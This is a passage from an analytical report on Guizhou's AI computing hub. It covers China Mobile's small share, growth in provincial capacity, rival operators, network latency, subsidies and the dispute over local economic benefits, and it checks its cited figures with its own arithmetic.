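央广网 also describes a three-level water-cooling system at the data center that combines chillers, plate heat exchangers and natural cold. In a plate heat exchanger, warm water from the server rooms gives off its heat through thin metal plates to colder water on the other side. The system doesn't quite match the outdoor units at Xinghe, so it may serve another building on the site.

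## The center's share of the Guizhou hub

China Mobile owns a tiny part of Guizhou's computing power. The province's total grew from 0.84 EFLOPS around 2021 to 176 EFLOPS in August 2026, according to 贵州日报. The number of major data centers open or under construction rose from 7 to 50, of which 40 are running.

### How the hub grew

Nearly all the growth came from AI cards. *贵州做强做优数字经济 数智赋能高质量发展* (人民日报, 2026) puts the total at 176.57 EFLOPS at the end of July 2026, with AI computing making up 98.35 percent, which leaves about 2.9 EFLOPS of general computing.

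Guizhou has more than 400,000 servers, according to 科技日报, and more than 420,000 AI chips, according to *智算涌流，聚数成势！* (贵州广播电视台, 2026). If each AI server holds eight chips, about 52,500 servers, or roughly an eighth of the total, would supply 98 percent of the province's computing power.

In the table, the 2024 figures come from China Daily's *Gui'an pioneers in sustainable development of data centers* (2024), and the 85 EFLOPS figure comes from Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China’s AI Data Centre Powerhouse?*. The January 2026 figure comes from *贵州持续推进数智产业发展* by Xinhua's economic service, 新华社中国经济信息社 (2026), and the October figure comes from 科技日报.

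| Date | Area | EFLOPS | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2021 | Guizhou | 0.84 | |
| July 2024 | Gui'an | 30.7 | 95,800 |
| During 2025 | Guizhou | 85 | |
| January 2026 | Guizhou | 160 | |
| July 2026 | Guizhou | 176.57 | over 420,000 |
| October 2026 | Guizhou | 179 | |

China Daily (2026) puts the 2025 figure at "over 150" EFLOPS, which is consistent with the 160 and nearly triple the 2024 total. Investment in computing facilities was more than 22 billion yuan in 2025.

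Growth has since slowed. The province added almost 17 EFLOPS between January and July 2026, but only about 2.4 in the next three months. To reach its target of 190 EFLOPS by the end of 2026, it would have to add another 11 in the last two months of the year.

The computing capacity reported for Gui'an is nearly equal to that reported for the whole province. Guiyang and Gui'an together had more than 174 EFLOPS in August 2026, according to 贵州广播电视台, or about 99 percent of the provincial total. In November, however, 央广网 reported more than 180 EFLOPS for Gui'an alone, above the latest provincial figure of 179. Either the province had passed 180 by then, or the article used a provincial figure for Gui'an.

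Officials place Guizhou in the country's "first tier", but it isn't the largest hub. The Qingyang cluster in Gansu province has 306,000P, or 306 EFLOPS, according to 新华网's *算力网建设为中国西部撑起数字未来* (2026). 新华社's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) reports that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026. Guizhou has about 8 percent of that.

### China Mobile's share

The 143P that China Mobile owns in Guiyang is 0.08 percent of the hub's computing power. The 700P given for the whole site, which probably includes other institutions' equipment, is 0.4 percent.

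| | Computing power | Relative to 176 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile's own cards in Guiyang | 143P | 0.08 percent |
| China Mobile's whole Guiyang data center | about 700P | 0.4 percent |
| The announced Guiyang center (estimate) | 7,400 to 8,500P | 4 to 5 percent |
| China Telecom's Gui'an park | over 20,000P | over 11 percent |

These percentages are meaningful only if the figures behind them use the same number format. None of the 2026 articles on the provincial total states its format, but the chip count suggests FP16. Dividing the AI part of the total by 420,000 chips gives about 413 TFLOPS per chip, which is a normal FP16 rate for a recent Chinese chip and more than five times the FP32 rate of Huawei's Ascend 910B.

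The 143P figure is probably in FP16 too, so the 0.08 percent share should be about right. The 700P figure may be in FP32, in which case converting it at China Mobile's apparent rate of 3.3 to 1 would give about 2,300P, or 1.3 percent of the hub.

By number of chips, China Mobile's share is 0.12 percent, because its 512 cards average only 279 TFLOPS, about two-thirds of the hub's average.

The announced center would have made up a much larger share of the hub in 2024 than it would now. Gui'an had 95,800 AI chips in July 2024, so another 22,000 would have increased the total by 23 percent. The hub has since added more than ten times as many chips as China Mobile was apparently planning.

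### China Telecom and Huawei Cloud

China Telecom, another of the three state-owned carriers, built the kind of center in Gui'an that China Mobile had announced. Its AI capacity there grew from 2P at the planning stage to more than 10,000P by January 2026, according to an article in 环球网 by Huang Daiyong, a member of the project team. By August, Gu Wei, a deputy general manager at the park, put the total at more than 20,000P. That is about 140 times what China Mobile owns in Guiyang and more than twice the estimate for the announced center. The capacity may not be in a single cluster, because the park has many buildings and also sells general computing.

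Builders have finished the main structures of two more AI centers at the park, and new servers will soon follow, according to People's Daily Online's *Computing services revenue exceeds 80 bln yuan in SW China's Guizhou* (2026).

Huawei Cloud probably contributes more than China Telecom, but it does not seem to have published a FLOPS figure for Gui'an. Its campus there covers 101.4 hectares and has room for over a million servers, and the first phase opened in September 2021, according to News Hub Asia's *Accommodating over 1 million servers, world’s largest HUAWEI Cloud data center*. That is more than twice the number of servers in the whole province in 2026, so the server figure must describe capacity, not installed machines.

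Environmental filings show that Huawei has kept expanding. *贵安华为云数据中心高端园A4地块220kV变电站工程* (李, 蒋 and colleagues, 2024) assesses a 220-kilovolt substation for one part of the campus, and *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (徐, 2025) assesses another for a new area at Machang. Substations of this voltage serve very large loads, but we can't infer from them how many AI cards Huawei has installed.

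In July 2024, Gui'an had 30.7 EFLOPS from 95,800 chips. They averaged about 320 TFLOPS each, which matches the FP16 rate of the fastest Ascend 910 in Huawei's older servers. This suggests that most of the hub's AI chips were then Huawei's, although some may have been in other companies' data centers. DIGITIMES reports that about 90 percent of the hub's equipment was Chinese-made when its total computing power was 85 EFLOPS.

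Subtracting China Telecom's 20 EFLOPS from the 2026 total leaves about 156 for Huawei, Tencent, China Unicom, China Mobile and everyone else. Huawei could account for most of this, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

Huawei's cloud business has its national headquarters in Guizhou and has also brought in more than 100 partner firms, 科技日报 reports. Thirteen AI companies have moved into its "AI factory" in Gui'an, according to *投资贵州算力正当时*, an official appeal to investors published by 天眼新闻 (2026).

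### Hosting and long-distance links

China Mobile supplies the hub with buildings and network connections as well as cards, so counting only its cards understates its role. Huawei is one of about 30 institutions in China Mobile's Guiyang data center, so some of Huawei's capacity in the province may be part of China Mobile's 700P. Adding the two companies' totals could count that capacity twice.

China Mobile's long-distance network uses 400G links, which carry 400 gigabits per second on a single wavelength of light. One line carries 80 wavelengths, or 32 terabits per second, four times the capacity of the older system, according to Huawei's *全系列400G/800G解决方案*. The network connects all eight national hubs. In 2023, China Mobile and Huawei tested the technology over 6,028 kilometers between Gui'an and the port city of Ningbo without converting the light back into electrical signals along the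 way, according to cyberms's 2024 forum post *中国移动即将官宣:自主研发的全球首条400G全光省级骨干网正式商用*.

This capacity matters most for moving large datasets. Huang writes that a company in the Guangdong area could send a petabyte to Guizhou in a few minutes over China Telecom's new cable from Guangzhou. A petabyte would take about five and a half hours on one 400G wavelength and just over four minutes on all 80 together, so Huang's claim holds only if one customer can use roughly the whole line.

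#### The 14-millisecond claim

PR Newswire reports that data travels 2,800 kilometers over China Mobile's network in 14 milliseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometer of glass fiber, or about 14 milliseconds for 2,800 kilometers. The claim is physically possible but leaves no time for switches or other equipment, so the figure was probably calculated rather than measured. It also covers only one direction, so a round trip would take at least 28 milliseconds.

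The 400G technology has little effect on this delay, because it lets a link carry more data at once but doesn't make the light travel faster. Shorter cable routes and fewer stops do reduce it. Huang writes that China Telecom's Guangzhou cable cut the delay by 33 percent, partly because data no longer had to pass through intermediate cities.

Other advertised delays are harder to compare because it is unclear whether they are one-way or round-trip. Gu gives a delay of less than 15 milliseconds from China Telecom's park to Beijing. This must be one-way, since Beijing is about 1,700 kilometers away in a straight line and a round trip through fiber would take at least 17 milliseconds. China Mobile's goal is 20 milliseconds nationwide, 5 within a province and 1 within a city, according to 每经网 (2026).

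Such delays are harmless for most of the work Guizhou wants to attract. Backups and film rendering can run for hours without anyone waiting for each result. In AI training, distance from the customer matters only when data is uploaded or the finished model is downloaded. A chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice another 28 milliseconds.

The delay can add up when software makes many requests in sequence. An AI agent that calls a model 100 times, one call after another, would lose 2.8 seconds. It would also be a bad idea to control fast machinery from 2,800 kilometers away, or to split one training run between Guiyang and the coast, because the cards in a run must exchange data at every step.

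### Customers and subsidies

More than 90 percent of the hub's users come from outside Guizhou. 新华网 reports that the province has supplied computing power for training several Chinese models, including Kimi, DeepSeek and Huawei's Pangu, and for rendering more than 160 films.

Some customers buy computing time through intermediaries. Suanjia, a Guiyang company with no server room, connects users to more than 10,000 cards in 11 computing centers across the country. It has sold over 40 million card-hours, equivalent to running each of those cards for about five and a half months.

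Officials claim that more than 96 percent of Guizhou's computing power is in use. They do not define "use", which may include cards that customers have rented but left idle. The national figure of 71.4 percent in Xinhua's report measures how full the racks are, so the two figures are not comparable.

The province's computing services earned 82.4 billion yuan in 2025. That is almost 200,000 yuan for every AI chip in the hub in August 2026, well over half the price China Mobile paid per card that year. Card rental alone could hardly bring in that much, so the total probably includes other cloud services, and perhaps sales that Huawei Cloud records at its Guizhou headquarters for work done elsewhere.

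Low costs are the main attraction. A Huawei Cloud manager estimates that computing in Guiyang costs about 30 percent less than on the coast because of cheaper power, the climate and the scale of operations. Guizhou also issues computing vouchers, which refund part of a customer's bill. In April 2026, the province raised the refund for AI computing from 3 percent of the bill to as much as 30 percent. The vouchers also cover model services, datasets and adapting software to Chinese chips.

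By August, the province had paid out more than 138 million yuan to over 270 firms, more than 90 percent of them from outside Guizhou. The average payment, about 500,000 yuan, is useful to a small company. But at the 30 percent rate, the full fund of 140 million yuan would support only about 470 million yuan of purchases, or 0.6 percent of the hub's 2025 revenue, so vouchers can't be the reason most customers come.

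### The dispute over local benefits

Because most customers are elsewhere, it is less clear what people in Guizhou gain. Researchers at DSET, a Taiwan-based institute, consider the effect on local incomes limited, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country. Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University told AFP that data centers do not necessarily create many other local jobs.

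The wage comparison is weak evidence against the present AI centers, because more than 80 percent of the hub's computing power arrived after July 2024, too late to affect a ten-year average much. The comparison is better evidence against the hope that the first decade of data centers would by itself make the province's workers richer.

Debt is a more immediate concern. In 2024, Guizhou ranked 30th among Chinese provinces for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to GDP, where a higher number means a heavier burden. AFP attributes this to general infrastructure spending and incentives for data center builders, but doesn't separate the two. The vouchers are much too small to affect the debt significantly. Roads, power lines and cheap land for the data centers could cost far more, but AFP gives no figures for them.

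The provincial finance department (贵州省财政厅) is more positive. Its *贵州省 2025 年预算执行情况和 2026 年预算草案的报告* (2026), presented seven months before the AFP article, reports revenue growth of 2.5 percent and progress in reducing financial risks. The same budget shows that Guizhou depends heavily on Beijing, since the province raised 222 billion yuan itself and received 386 billion from the central government.

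The Gui'an residents AFP interviewed were positive too. Li Xixiu said that all the villagers in the neighborhood could now find jobs nearby, and a shopkeeper, Shu Peihua, described better transport and more trade. AFP notes that China tightly controls dissent, which makes such interviews hard to interpret. But the residents may well be right about their own area even if the researchers are right about the province, since nearly all the data centers are in and around Gui'an. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Data centers anchor Gui'an's growth surge*, also describe young people moving there to work in digital industries.

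Some local commentators also want more than additional computing power. 熊 (2026), in *算力要跑得快，产业要扎得深*, a commentary for the provincial broadcaster, argues that other places can build server rooms too, and that residents' incomes are a better test of success than signing ceremonies. Officials hope data labeling, in which workers mark up images, text and video for AI training, will help spread the benefits. The industry employed more than 12,000 people in Guizhou in May 2026. But labelers don't need to work near the servers, so these jobs may be in the province more because of its low wages and subsidies than because of its data centers.
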